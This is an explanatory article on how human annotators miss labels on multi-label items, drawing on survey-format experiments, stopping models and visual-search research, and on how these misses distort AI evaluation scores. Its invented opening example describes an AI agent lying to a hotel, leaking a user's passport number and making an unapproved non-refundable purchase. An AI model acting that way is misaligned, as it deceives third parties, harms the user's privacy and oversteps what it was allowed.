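# Human annotation errors on items that need many labels, and their effect on AI evaluation

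## Multi-label tasks and the human labels used to score models

Researchers often evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems by comparing their answers with labels that people assigned to the same items. An item can be a sentence, an image, a sound clip or a record of what an AI system did. Many of these evaluations use multi-label tasks, in which any number of labels from a fixed list can be correct for one item. The people who assign the labels, called annotators, sometimes omit a label that applies, and they may do so more often when an item needs many labels. Because their labels serve as the answer key, these omissions affect the systems' scores.

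In an invented example, a user asks an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser) to book a hotel room. The agent gives the hotel a false reason for wanting a discount, pastes the user's passport number into a chat window on an unrelated site, and pays for a non-refundable room without asking the user. Three of the ten problems on the annotator's list apply to the transcript: deception, privacy breach and unsafe purchase. The annotator stops reading after the false reason, ticks "deception" and goes on to the next transcript, missing the other two labels.

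An item's label count, written *k*, is the number of labels that are truly correct for it. The hotel transcript has *k* = 3, which is not unusually high. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcript in which an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and ended up inventing them. Human annotators had marked four issues in it: poor retrieval, wasteful repetition, a formatting error and the fabricated answer. The transcript comes from a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with an answer key) that Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues built from 148 agent transcripts in *TRAIL* (2025). Their annotators marked 841 errors, or 5.68 per transcript. The number of distinct labels is lower because one kind of error can recur within a transcript. Images can need even more labels. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) reports a mean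 of 4.74 applicable labels per image in a test set with 504 possible labels, and one image had 21.

### How people make the reference labels

A benchmark's reference labels are the labels it treats as correct. Researchers also call them "ground truth", a term that overstates how reliable they are. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams, and found four stages common to most projects. A team first selects the items and writes the guidelines. It then chooses and trains annotators and collects their answers. Next it checks the quality of those answers, usually by measuring how far annotators agree, and finally it settles on one answer per item. Researchers often call labels from experts "gold labels", and labels derived from several annotators' answers,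 for instance by majority, "silver labels".

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe one such project in unusual detail in *Repair or Resample?*. They collected 536 transcripts in which groups of cooperating AI agents failed at web tasks. Each transcript could receive any combination of four labels: the agents violated a constraint of the task, repeated themselves or stalled, left a runtime problem unresolved, or acted inconsistently with their own plan. The annotators, all with software-engineering backgrounds, first practised on examples with known answers. Three of them then labelled every transcript independently. A fourth, who could overrule all three, read the full transcript and their answers and decided on the final labels. This produced 1,482 labels, a mean of 2.77 per transcript.

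The fourth annotator changed the pooled labels of the first three in 113 of the 536 transcripts. These changes added 123 labels that none of the three had marked and removed 69 that at least one of them had, including 16 that all three had marked. This supports a warning from Harvey and colleagues that agreement among annotators does not establish that they are right.

Most projects can't afford such a reviewer for every item, and many decide the final labels by vote. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of long agent transcripts, keeps a label if at least two of three annotators chose it, so a correct label that only one annotator noticed is dropped. When several mistakes contributed to a failure, its annotators mark only the earliest, so the later ones are absent from the reference labels by design. A missing label is an error only if the guidelines asked for every label that applies, as they did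 for Luan and colleagues and do in the hotel example.

### Five ways to score an answer

The same formulas apply when scoring an annotator against the true labels and a model against the reference labels. The table shows the scores for the annotator who ticked only "deception".

| Measure | Definition | Hotel transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the assigned labels that are correct | 1 of 1 = 1.00 |
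| Recall | Share of the correct labels that the answer contains | 1 of 3 = 0.33 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*: 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) | 0.67 / 1.33 = 0.50 |
| Exact match | 1 if the whole set of labels is right, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Per-label accuracy | Share of the yes-or-no decisions, one per label on the list, that are right | 8 of 10 = 0.80 |

The same answer can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. Precision doesn't count omitted labels, but recall does, and real annotators can show the same imbalance between the two as the invented one. *Multi-Label Topic Model for Financial Textual Data* (2023) compared the topics seven annotators assigned to sentences with gold labels and found an average precision of 85.1% and an average recall of 54.4%. The topics these annotators assigned were usually correct, but they often left out topics that the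 gold labels included.

Per-label accuracy makes results look better than the other four measures do, because most labels don't apply to most items and every correctly empty box counts as a success. An annotator who ticked nothing on the hotel transcript would still score 0.70. Some papers report the complement, the share of wrong decisions, which is called Hamming loss. Per-label accuracy can be far higher than exact match. For one sentiment classifier, *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification Performance* (2025) reports a per-label accuracy of about 0.97 and an exact match of about 0.31.

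Exact match gives no partial credit. *PsychiatryBench* (2025), which tests language models on psychiatric questions, uses it where getting the full set right matters, and reports it alongside an F1 score that gives credit for partly correct answers. With exact match, any error in the answer key also makes a fully correct answer score zero. If the key for the hotel transcript listed only "deception", for example, a model that correctly reported all three problems would get no credit.

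Scores for a whole test set also depend on how the evaluator averages. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), which covers work on hate speech, distinguishes averaging scores computed for each item from averaging scores computed for each label. A third option is to pool every decision and compute the score once. For recall, pooling gives an item with six correct labels six times the weight of an item with one. If annotators miss a larger share of the labels on items with high *k*, pooled recall will be lower than recall averaged over items, even though the answers are the same.

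### The claim, and the arithmetic that can imitate it

Annotator recall is the share of an item's correct labels that one annotator marks, and *a*(*k*) is its average over items with label count *k*. The claim under examination is that **annotator recall falls as the label count rises**, so *a*(*k*) decreases in *k*. For example, an annotator would be less likely to mark a privacy breach if it were one of six problems in a transcript than if it were the only one.

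That claim is stronger than "annotators make more mistakes on items with more labels", which is almost automatically true. Suppose an annotator finds each correct label with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and never adds a false one. The chance of a perfect answer on an item with *k* correct labels is then 0.9 to the power *k*. It drops from 0.90 at *k* = 1 to 0.53 at *k* = 6, even though the annotator's recall stays at 0.9. The table compares this annotator with a hypothetical one whose recall falls by two percentage points for each additional label.

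| *k* | Constant recall | Exact match | Declining recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.26 |

Exact match falls steeply for both annotators, so a drop in exact match is not evidence that effort fell. Two other common measures have the same flaw. The constant annotator's expected number of missed labels per item rises from 0.1 to 0.6 because there are more labels to miss. With a list of ten labels, that annotator's per-label accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.94. Of these measures, only recall stays constant when thoroughness does, which is why the claim is about recall.

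Comparing exact match with the predicted 0.53 helps only if the misses are independent, and they may not be. An annotator who skims one transcript and studies the next will miss labels in clusters, and clustered misses affect fewer items. With recall fixed at 0.9 for every label and no false labels, exact match at *k* = 6 can range from 0.40, if no two misses fall on the same item, to 0.90, if all the misses fall on the same items. A figure below 0.40 would rule out constant recall of 0.9, but a figure within the range would neither confirm nor rule it out.

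For each of the four labels in Luan and colleagues' data, all three initial annotators agreed on whether it applied in 69% to 91% of transcripts. They agreed on all four labels in only 52%. If disagreements on different labels were independent, that figure would be 41%, the product of the four single-label rates, so the disagreements clustered somewhat in the same transcripts. Most of the gap between the single-label rates and 52% still comes from requiring agreement on all four labels. These rates pool transcripts with different label counts, so they can't show whether recall falls with *k*.

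### Effort, difficulty, ambiguity and fatigue

Even if recall does decline on items with many labels, the cause would remain unclear, because these items may differ from others in several ways. Effort is the work of checking the whole item for every label on the list. Difficulty is the chance that an annotator who does all of that work still misjudges a label. Ambiguity is the extent to which the guidelines allow more than one defensible answer. Fatigue is a decline in the annotator's performance over a session, regardless of which item comes next.

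An item with few labels can take as much effort to annotate as one with many. A transcript with a single problem on its last page takes as long to check as one with six problems. Deshpande and colleagues report 30 to 40 minutes of annotation per transcript, and presumably much of that is reading, which annotators must do however many errors they find. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction between a complex task and a complex answer. For example, an elaborate review of a computer program may end in one word, "correct" or "incorrect". The number of labels annotators must consider is a separate factor from the number that apply. *Much Ado About Time* (2016), on labelling videos, accepts that annotators who answer questions about every label at once will have lower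 recall than those who answer only a handful. This could happen even on a video where only one label applies.

Ambiguity is the easiest of the four to mistake for carelessness. In the data of Luan and colleagues, all three initial annotators missed 123 labels, 86 of which were for repeated or stalled progress. They missed 30% of the final labels of that type, compared with 3% of the other three types combined. The rule for this label is hard to apply because repetition counts only once the transcript has established that the current plan cannot succeed, so a first failure or one justified retry is not enough. Three people can read every line and still disagree with the fourth about when that point is reached. The pattern also shows that real misses can be far from independent. If each annotator had found each label independently with probability 0.9, all three would have missed one or two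 of the 1,482 labels, rather than 123.

*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe agent transcripts, is a similar case, but the number of labels plays no part because annotators gave one label for each of three questions. Three graduate students labelled 50 transcripts. Their answers matched the benchmark's 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk and equally often on the resulting harm, but only 67.3% of the time on how the agent had failed. *ATBench* attributes the difference to categories that are closer in meaning, and concludes that models' low scores on the same question are partly due to ambiguous labels.

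Overlapping categories can also inflate *k*. TRAIL's label list has one entry for deviating from the task and another for failing to follow the instruction and doing something else instead. Madvil and colleagues found a step in one transcript that carried both labels for the same behaviour. The agent had skipped a search it was supposed to run and answered from memory. The second label raised the transcript's label count by one without adding another problem for an annotator to find.

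## How annotators avoid work and stop before finding every label

The annotator in the hotel example read until one label clearly applied, ticked it and moved on. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer that seems good enough instead of doing all the work the question asks for. The economist Herbert Simon described the idea in 1956. Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, applied it to questionnaires and proposed that some respondents satisfice when a careful answer would take substantial mental effort.

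A careful answer takes four steps: understanding the question, searching memory for relevant information, combining that information into a judgment, and matching the judgment to one of the answers offered. In weak satisficing, people take all four steps carelessly. They choose the first acceptable answer, or agree with whatever the question asserts. In strong satisficing, they skip steps altogether, for instance by saying "don't know" or answering at random. The hotel annotator satisficed weakly by settling for the first acceptable label.

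Krosnick expected the likelihood of satisficing to be roughly proportional to *D* / (*A* × *M*), where *D* is task difficulty, *A* is the respondent's ability and *M* is their motivation. Because the terms multiply, difficulty increases satisficing more when motivation is low. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues reviewed 141 articles relevant to the theory in *Satisficing in Surveys* (2019). Difficulty had a significant effect on answers in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it, and motivation in 39 of 57. About a fifth of all the articles found no main effect of difficulty, ability or motivation. Only five of the 141 measured the accuracy of answers. Most relied on suspicious patterns, such as a preference for the first option, so the literature is better evidence that people take shortcuts than that the shortcuts produce wrong answers.

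Annotators, like survey respondents, read a prompt and pick from a fixed set of answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that findings about respondents should therefore carry over to annotators, but they also list differences. Survey respondents answer many different questions, mostly about themselves, whereas annotators make the same kind of judgment about outside material over and over, often for as long as they choose to continue. An annotator with a long transcript also has far more to read than a survey respondent, and so can skip more.

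### Blank boxes

Many multi-label tasks show the annotator a list with the instruction "select all that apply". An annotator can leave a box blank without clicking or even deciding whether the label applies. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) gives three reasons why a box may be blank: the option doesn't apply, the respondent is undecided, or the respondent overlooked it. A dataset built from such a list usually stores all three as "no".

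The list also doesn't show whether an answer is complete. An annotator can tick one label for the hotel and submit the annotation without reading the other nine. Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which some respondents did not read all the options in select-all questions. If annotators must instead answer yes or no for each label, "no" also takes a click, so they have to reach the end of the list.

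### Experiments with both formats

Smyth and colleagues compared select-all lists with separate yes/no questions 16 times in surveys of Washington State University students, assigning the students to a format at random. Students marked an average of 4.1 options per question on the select-all lists and answered "yes" to 5.0 in the yes/no format. In the web surveys, where the researchers could measure time, the yes/no format took about two and a half times as long. Clicking "no" took some of the extra time, but the researchers judged the difference too large for clicking alone to explain.

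Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, ran a larger test for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They asked 4,581 American adults about twelve unwelcome experiences, six of their own and six that could also have happened to a family member. A random half saw select-all lists, and the other half answered yes or no to each item. The yes/no half reported all twelve experiences more often, by 8 percentage points on average. For example, 19% of the yes/no half said a health insurer had denied them coverage, compared with 13% of the select-all half, and 52% reported overcharging by a mechanic or home repairman, compared with 36%.

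If every "yes" answer was true, the select-all list captured about 68% of the insurance denials and 69% of the overcharging. That would be a serious loss of recall, even though people could answer the questions from memory without reading anything long.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics ran a similar experiment in 2023 with 1,008 members of a web panel, which was not a random sample of the population. Kaplan, Yu and Williams (2025), in *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options*, report that respondents answered "yes" more often than they ticked boxes on all four topics. The researchers also counted the people who skipped a whole question and those who answered "no" to everything.

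| Topic | Increase with yes/no format (points) | Select-all: no box ticked | Yes/no: question skipped | Yes/no: all answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to surveys | 15.0 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Steps taken to find work | 10.6 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| Appliances in the home | 7.7 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Apps used for purchases | 3.2 | 14.9% | 1.0% | 16.0% |

A blank list on a select-all form looks the same whether nothing applied or the person skipped the question, but the last two rates in each row help to distinguish the two. For apps, the share of blank lists was close to the share of people who answered "no" throughout, so most of the blanks probably meant that the person had used none of the apps. For job searches, hardly anyone answered "no" to every step, but about as many people skipped the yes/no question as left the list blank, so those blanks were probably skipped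 questions.

The yes/no format added only about 25 seconds to the median time for the Bureau's survey, which was under four minutes in both versions. Kaplan and colleagues still suggest select-all lists for facts and behaviours that apply to few people, where there is less to miss and saving effort matters more.

In *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes*, Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues (2015) pooled the earlier research and found that the yes/no format multiplies the rate of positive answers by 1.42 compared with the check-all format.

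The gap doesn't simply grow with the number of options that apply. When Smyth and colleagues asked students about their possessions, the students reported an average of 6.7 with yes/no questions and 6.4 with a list, a shortfall of about 4%. When the question was which university sports teams they followed, the averages were lower, at 3.6 and 2.6, but the shortfall was 28%. Topic evidently matters a great deal. Because these averages come from different questions rather than from people with different true counts, they don't show that longer true answers have larger shortfalls.

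### Accuracy or agreement

More "yes" answers are an improvement only if they are correct. Survey researchers have long known about acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, which can affect answers to yes/no questions but not checklists. A lazy respondent may leave boxes blank on a checklist and click "yes" on a series of questions, in which case the true number of "yes" answers lies somewhere between the two results. Krosnick's theory classifies both shortcuts as weak satisficing, so it doesn't establish which format is more accurate.

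Lau and Kennedy chose their twelve experiences with this objection in mind. People have little reason to falsely claim that they lost a home to foreclosure or went through addiction treatment, and some reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers therefore reasonably treated the higher figures as more accurate, but they had no records to check this against. Kaplan and colleagues didn't know the true answers either, and Callegaro and colleagues describe the few studies that attempted validation as inconclusive.

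Smyth and colleagues tested for acquiescence by adding a "neutral" or "don't know" option to two of their yes/no questions. If undecided students had been saying "yes" to avoid seeming disagreeable, the new option should have drawn answers away from "yes", but it didn't. The test would not detect someone who clicks "yes" without thinking, because they have no reason to switch to "neutral".

In *Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"*, Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues (2015) asked British adults which of eight measures would reduce poverty and which of eight things they liked about their neighbourhood. Using yes/no questions instead of a "check all that apply" list raised the average rate of positive answers from 35.9% to 60.9% on poverty and from 49.3% to 72.4% on neighbourhoods. The researchers then interviewed 37 people about how they had chosen their answers. On the poverty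 questions, those who had answered without much thought had almost always said "yes", and so had most of those whose real view was "it depends".

The two groups of researchers also disagree about how to interpret slow answers. In Smyth and colleagues' data, students who spent longer than average on a select-all list ticked 5.6 options, and the others ticked 3.7. The researchers took this as a sign that people who make more effort tick options they would otherwise miss, although a student with more options to tick would also need more time. In the British data, people who spent longer than average on the list still chose fewer items than the yes/no group. On the question about poverty, they chose 3.70 items and the yes/no group chose 5.34.

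The gaps in the British study, at 23 to 25 points, were about three times the average gap in the Pew experiment, and attitude questions also produced the largest gap in the Bureau's. A plausible explanation is that a tendency to agree inflates "yes" answers to opinion questions, such as whether higher pensions would reduce poverty. On questions of fact, such as whether an insurer refused a claim, the list may lose more true answers than the yes/no format adds false ones. Annotation labels include both matters of fact, such as whether an agent pasted a passport number into a chat window, and matters of judgment, such as whether it repeated itself wastefully. Yes/no questions could recover missed factual labels but add false labels where judgment is needed.

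### Hate speech labels from five screen layouts

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, made the comparison with annotators. They recruited 917 people in the United States to decide whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts. In every layout, three annotators labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets, so differences between the rows below come from the layout or from chance differences between the groups of annotators.

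| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one select-all screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

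The select-all screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use this layout, since it needs the fewest clicks. In the last two layouts, annotators assigned each label less often when it came in their second pass through the tweets. This could be due to fatigue, though the researchers had not tested for it.

They then trained BERT, a language model widely used for classifying text, separately on the labels from each layout. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on tweets that have a label and its accuracy on tweets that don't. Against test labels pooled from all five layouts, the model trained on select-all data scored 0.772 on offensive language, while the other four scored between 0.792 and 0.802. On hate speech it scored 0.690, in the middle of the others' range. Its lower score on offensive language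 shows that it learned a different standard, not necessarily a worse one. Pooling puts it at a disadvantage because four fifths of the pooled labels came from annotators who had used a different layout.

A model's score also depended partly on the layout that annotators used to label the test data. When Kern and colleagues scored the models against select-all labels alone, the models performed below average on offensive language but better on hate speech than with labels from any other layout.

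Kern and colleagues are more cautious about the low select-all rates than Eckman and colleagues, who present the experiment as confirmation that the survey finding holds for annotation. Annotators may have satisficed by ticking one label and stopping when both applied, but seeing both labels together may also have led them to exaggerate the difference between hateful and merely offensive language. The hate speech button always came first, so its position could also have affected the rates. Kern and colleagues had no true labels to compare against and concluded that no layout was clearly best. They also describe an earlier experiment, by some of the same people, in which a single screen produced more offensive-language labels (40.0%) than either order of two screens (35.4% and 33.8%). Layout changes the labels, but the direction isn't consistent enough to blame satisficing alone. The later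 experiment also offered only two labels, so it can't show what happens when an item needs five or six.

### Labels that bring extra work

Some questionnaires attach follow-up questions to every "yes". Someone who reports owning a car might have to give its make, age and mileage. After a few rounds, respondents learn that answering "no" gets them to the end sooner, and some begin to answer "no" when the true answer is "yes". Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting. Eckman and colleagues consider it more extreme than ordinary satisficing because the respondent deliberately gives a wrong answer.

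Annotators can learn the same lesson from annotation forms. Suppose that every label ticked on the hotel transcript opens a box in which the annotator must quote the relevant step and explain the problem. Reporting six problems then means writing six explanations instead of one. Reading the transcript takes about as long in either case, but the boxes make an honest answer more work when there are more labels to report.

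*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 annotators in the United States. Each annotator saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that the screen attributed to an AI, and the annotator had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves and planted several kinds of errors. A random half of the annotators had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one, while the other half only had to click.

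The experiment varied two other things independently. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether a first impression of the AI affected later answers. Half of the annotators also learned that the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, where everyone saw the same four wrong values and three correct ones. They called accepting a wrong value undercorrection and rejecting a correct one overcorrection.

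Annotators who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections. They accepted more of the wrong values, as motivated misreporting would predict, but they also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (*p* = 0.028). A regression that controlled for the other conditions and annotator characteristics confirmed the drop in corrections but found no change in accuracy.

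Accuracy can stay level because the two kinds of error offset each other. If *U* is the rate of undercorrection and *O* the rate of overcorrection, accuracy on the seven tables is [4(1 − *U*) + 3(1 − *O*)] / 7. A rise of three percentage points in *U* exactly cancels a fall of four points in *O*. If six of the seven values had been wrong instead of four, the same two changes would have lowered accuracy by two points. Annotators let more mistakes through when reporting a mistake took more work, and this shift in the kind of error is the finding that applies to other tasks.

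Neither the bonus nor the first three values made a measurable difference. The bonus was small and most people could expect not to win it, but Beck and colleagues also suggest that many annotators were already doing their best. The results for different kinds of planted error fit that explanation, since annotators did worst on errors that took knowledge as well as effort to catch. They caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules.

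The annotators' opinions of AI made more difference than the bonus. People who had expressed favourable views of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong values and were less accurate than the sceptics. Everyone saw suggested values, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without suggestions. Each screen also concerned a single value, so the effort needed to make a correction varied between groups, but the number of labels did not.

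### A simple stopping model

A simple model, which nobody has fitted to annotation data, illustrates how stopping early could make recall fall as the number of correct labels rises. Suppose an annotator always finds a first correct label. After each label, the annotator either continues with probability *q*, finding another correct label if any remain, or submits the answer with probability 1 − *q*.

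The annotator finds the second label with probability *q*, the third with probability *q*², and so on. The expected number of labels found is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*^(*k*−1), which equals (1 − *q*^*k*) / (1 − *q*). Dividing by *k* gives the expected recall:

*a*(*k*) = (1 − *q*^*k*) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

| *k* | *q* = 0.95 | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
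| 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

An annotator with *q* = 0.8 looks perfect on items with one label but misses over a third of the labels on items with six. A project that tested its annotators only on single-label examples would not notice the problem.

The model assumes that *q* is the same after every label and that the annotator adds no false labels. If each label opens another box to fill in, *q* would probably drop as labels accumulate, and recall would fall faster than in the table. The model also assumes that an annotator who keeps looking always finds the next label, but people miss targets while still searching.

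The most important assumption is that finding a label prompts the annotator to stop. Suppose an annotator instead reads the first half of every transcript and ignores the rest. If problems are equally likely to occur anywhere, this annotator finds half of them on average, whether there is one or six. Recall is poor but doesn't depend on *k*. Laziness alone therefore doesn't make recall fall as *k* rises; annotators must also treat finding a label as a reason to stop.

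If people worked down a list and stopped once they had found something, they would choose an option more often when it was near the top than when it was near the bottom. Survey researchers call this a primacy effect, and the evidence for it is mixed. Smyth and colleagues reversed the order of the options for some students on ten select-all questions, and the effect appeared on eight of them among the faster half of respondents. Nicolaas and colleagues found no sign that faster respondents favoured the top of the list. In Pew's surveys, a list of personal traits produced a primacy effect of 14.4 points with select-all and none with yes/no questions, but on the twelve unwelcome experiences the effect was about the same size in both formats. Some people evidently stop early on some lists, but this is a much weaker claim than that *q* is constant for everyone.

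Paying per transcript could affect *q* because annotators who stop early earn more per hour. Suppose a company pays $10 per transcript. An annotator who spends 40 minutes on a full check earns $15 an hour, while one who finds a single problem and submits after ten minutes earns $60. The temptation to stop is greatest on the items with the most labels. If *k* problems are scattered at random through a transcript, the first one comes on average 1/(*k* + 1) of the way through, so stopping there saves half of the reading when there is one problem and six sevenths of it when there are six.

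Hourly pay removes that reward for speed but doesn't reward thoroughness. Kern and colleagues paid a fixed hourly wage, and their select-all screen still collected the fewest labels. Paying for each label found would raise *q*, but it would also reward annotators for inventing labels. Experiments on performance-based pay had given mixed results even before the bonus failed in Beck and colleagues' study. Some found that it increased engagement, and others found no effect.

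## Missed second and third targets in visual search

In the stopping model, an annotator who has found one label may not look for the next. In 1962 W. J. Tuddenham suggested that a radiologist who finds one abnormality in an X-ray becomes satisfied with the image's meaning, stops looking and misses a second abnormality. Radiologists came to call this error "satisfaction of search". *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026), a review of breast imaging, describes a 48-year-old woman whose mammogram showed a tumour in her right breast. The same mammogram showed a faint sign of another tumour in her left breast, but her doctors noticed it only after a CT scan.

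Nobody tested Tuddenham's explanation for about 30 years, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), a history of the research. Later studies confirmed that people miss second abnormalities but found little evidence that satisfaction was the reason. Students looking for letters on a screen made the same error, so it wasn't limited to medicine. Psychologists therefore adopted a name that assumes no cause, "subsequent search miss", for failing to find a further target after finding one in the same image. Breast radiologists still call it "satisfaction of search".

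### The same target, alone and with another

A faint abnormality is easy to miss whether or not the image contains another one. To learn whether the other one matters, researchers need to know how often people would have found the faint one by itself. Berbaum and colleagues introduced the basic comparison in radiology in 1990, and the fullest version has four steps:

1. Make an image with two targets, usually one that is easy to see and one that is hard.
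2. Make two copies and remove a different target from each.
3. Have people search the images, mark every target they find and say when they have finished.
4. Compare how often they find the hard target when it is alone with how often they find it when the easy target is also there.

The single-target image is the baseline. The two images differ only in whether the other target is present, so that target must cause any difference in the detection rate.

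All the explanations concern what happens after a person finds the first target, so many psychologists counted only the two-target images in which people found the easy target first. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that this restriction can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose people find the hard target 65% of the time and the easy one 90% of the time, and neither affects the other. In 1,000 two-target images, they will find both targets in 585 and only the easy target in 315. Suppose also that when they find both, they find the easy one first 80% of the time, which is 468 images. Among the images where the easy target came first, the detection rate for the hard target is then 468 / (468 + 315), or about 60%. The rate is lower than 65% only because the calculation leaves out the 117 images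 in which people found both targets but found the hard one first.

Becker and colleagues calculated the restricted rate expected if the targets had no influence on each other, and compared the observed rate with it. The effect disappeared in two of their own experiments, with 59 students in all, but only shrank in a data set from another laboratory. The table shows the size of the effect in that data set under four calculations. Sizes are given as Cohen's *d*, which here is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people.

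| Two-target images counted | Compared with | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Easy target found, first or second | All images with the hard target alone | 0.93 |
| Easy target found first | All images with the hard target alone | 1.63 |
| Easy target found first | Only the matching single-target images | 1.50 |
| Easy target found first | The rate expected if targets had no influence | 0.95 |

The simplest check is to count every two-target image, regardless of what people found first. This is also the closest comparison to annotator recall, which doesn't depend on the order in which someone ticks the labels.

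Accuracy on single-target displays, the baseline, can also change while accuracy on two-target displays stays the same. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, asked 84 students to find T shapes among similar L shapes. Every display contained one or two Ts. The researchers told 45 students this, but told the other 39 that there might be none. When a hard target appeared alone, students who knew that every display had a target found it 83% of the time, and the others found it 70% of the time. When an easy target was also present, both groups found the hard one 65% of the time. By one common measure, the effect was 25 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second, although the two groups were equally good at finding both targets.

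The difference came from students who would not give up before finding a target. Of the 45 who expected at least one target, 31 always searched displays with a single hard target until they found it or reached the 15-second limit. Only one of the other 39 did the same. Annotators who know that every transcript contains a problem have a similar reason to keep reading until they find one label, but that reason no longer applies once they have found it. Recall could then fall between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 largely because single-label items get an unusually thorough search.

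### Why people miss the second target

Tuddenham's explanation did badly in its first test. In 1991 Berbaum and colleagues timed radiologists reading chest X-rays, some of which had an extra nodule added. The radiologists missed more of the original abnormalities when the nodule was there, but they spent about as long on the image, so they had apparently gone on searching. In a 1995 eye-tracking experiment, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, which means stopping too soon does not explain those misses. In simpler laboratory displays, people had looked directly at about half of the targets they missed, so early stopping could explain more of the misses. Adamo and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who searched longer after finding one target missed fewer second targets.

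Another possible explanation is that finding one target biases people toward similar ones. In a simulated baggage check with close to 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when the two targets had the same colour or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. They missed the fewest when the targets were identical, but some of the effect remained.

Training may remove this bias toward second targets of the same kind as the first without removing the misses. *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) tested 34 people with breast-imaging experience and 42 undergraduates on simulated mammograms. Each image contained up to two lesions, either masses or calcifications (calcium deposits). Overall, people found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone and 29.6% of second lesions. The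 students found 36.7% of second lesions of the same kind as the first, but only 18.9% of those of the other kind. The experienced group found 29.4% and 29.8%, respectively. The 23-point overall drop is probably an overestimate, because the researchers used the matched-image calculation that barely reduced the bias in the table above.

The first target may also occupy working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is attending to. In an experiment by Cain and Mitroff, people missed fewer second targets if the first one disappeared from the screen after they found it. In a later experiment, the search ended when people found the first target, and the same display returned some trials later without it. People then found the remaining target as often as they found a target that had been alone from the start. Some misses also happen because attention lapses briefly after a find, so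 a target that the eyes reach about 200 to 500 milliseconds later may not register.

These explanations are compatible, and none accounts for all the results. By 2021 early stopping had the weakest support of the three.

### Faces in a forest

Total viewing time is a poor test of early stopping, because it includes the time people spend examining and reporting the first target. In 2013 Berbaum and colleagues studied chest CT scans, which show the body as a stack of slices. Again, adding a nodule made no significant difference to total time, but readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the rest.

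Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, separated searching from reporting. They gave 60 adults without medical training 30 minutes to find semi-transparent faces in 60 pictures of forests and jungles. Each picture contained zero, one or two faces. Easy faces stood out from the leaves around them, while hard ones blended in. Participants clicked on each face they found, said whether it was happy or angry, rated their confidence, and then resumed searching until they chose to finish. Thirty-six of the pictures had three matched versions, and each participant saw only one version of each. The researchers also ran a shorter version of the experiment with 18 radiologists at a conference.

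| | Lay participants | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy face found when alone | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Easy face found when a hard one was also there | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard face found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Hard face found when an easy one was also there | 48.1% | 50.0% |

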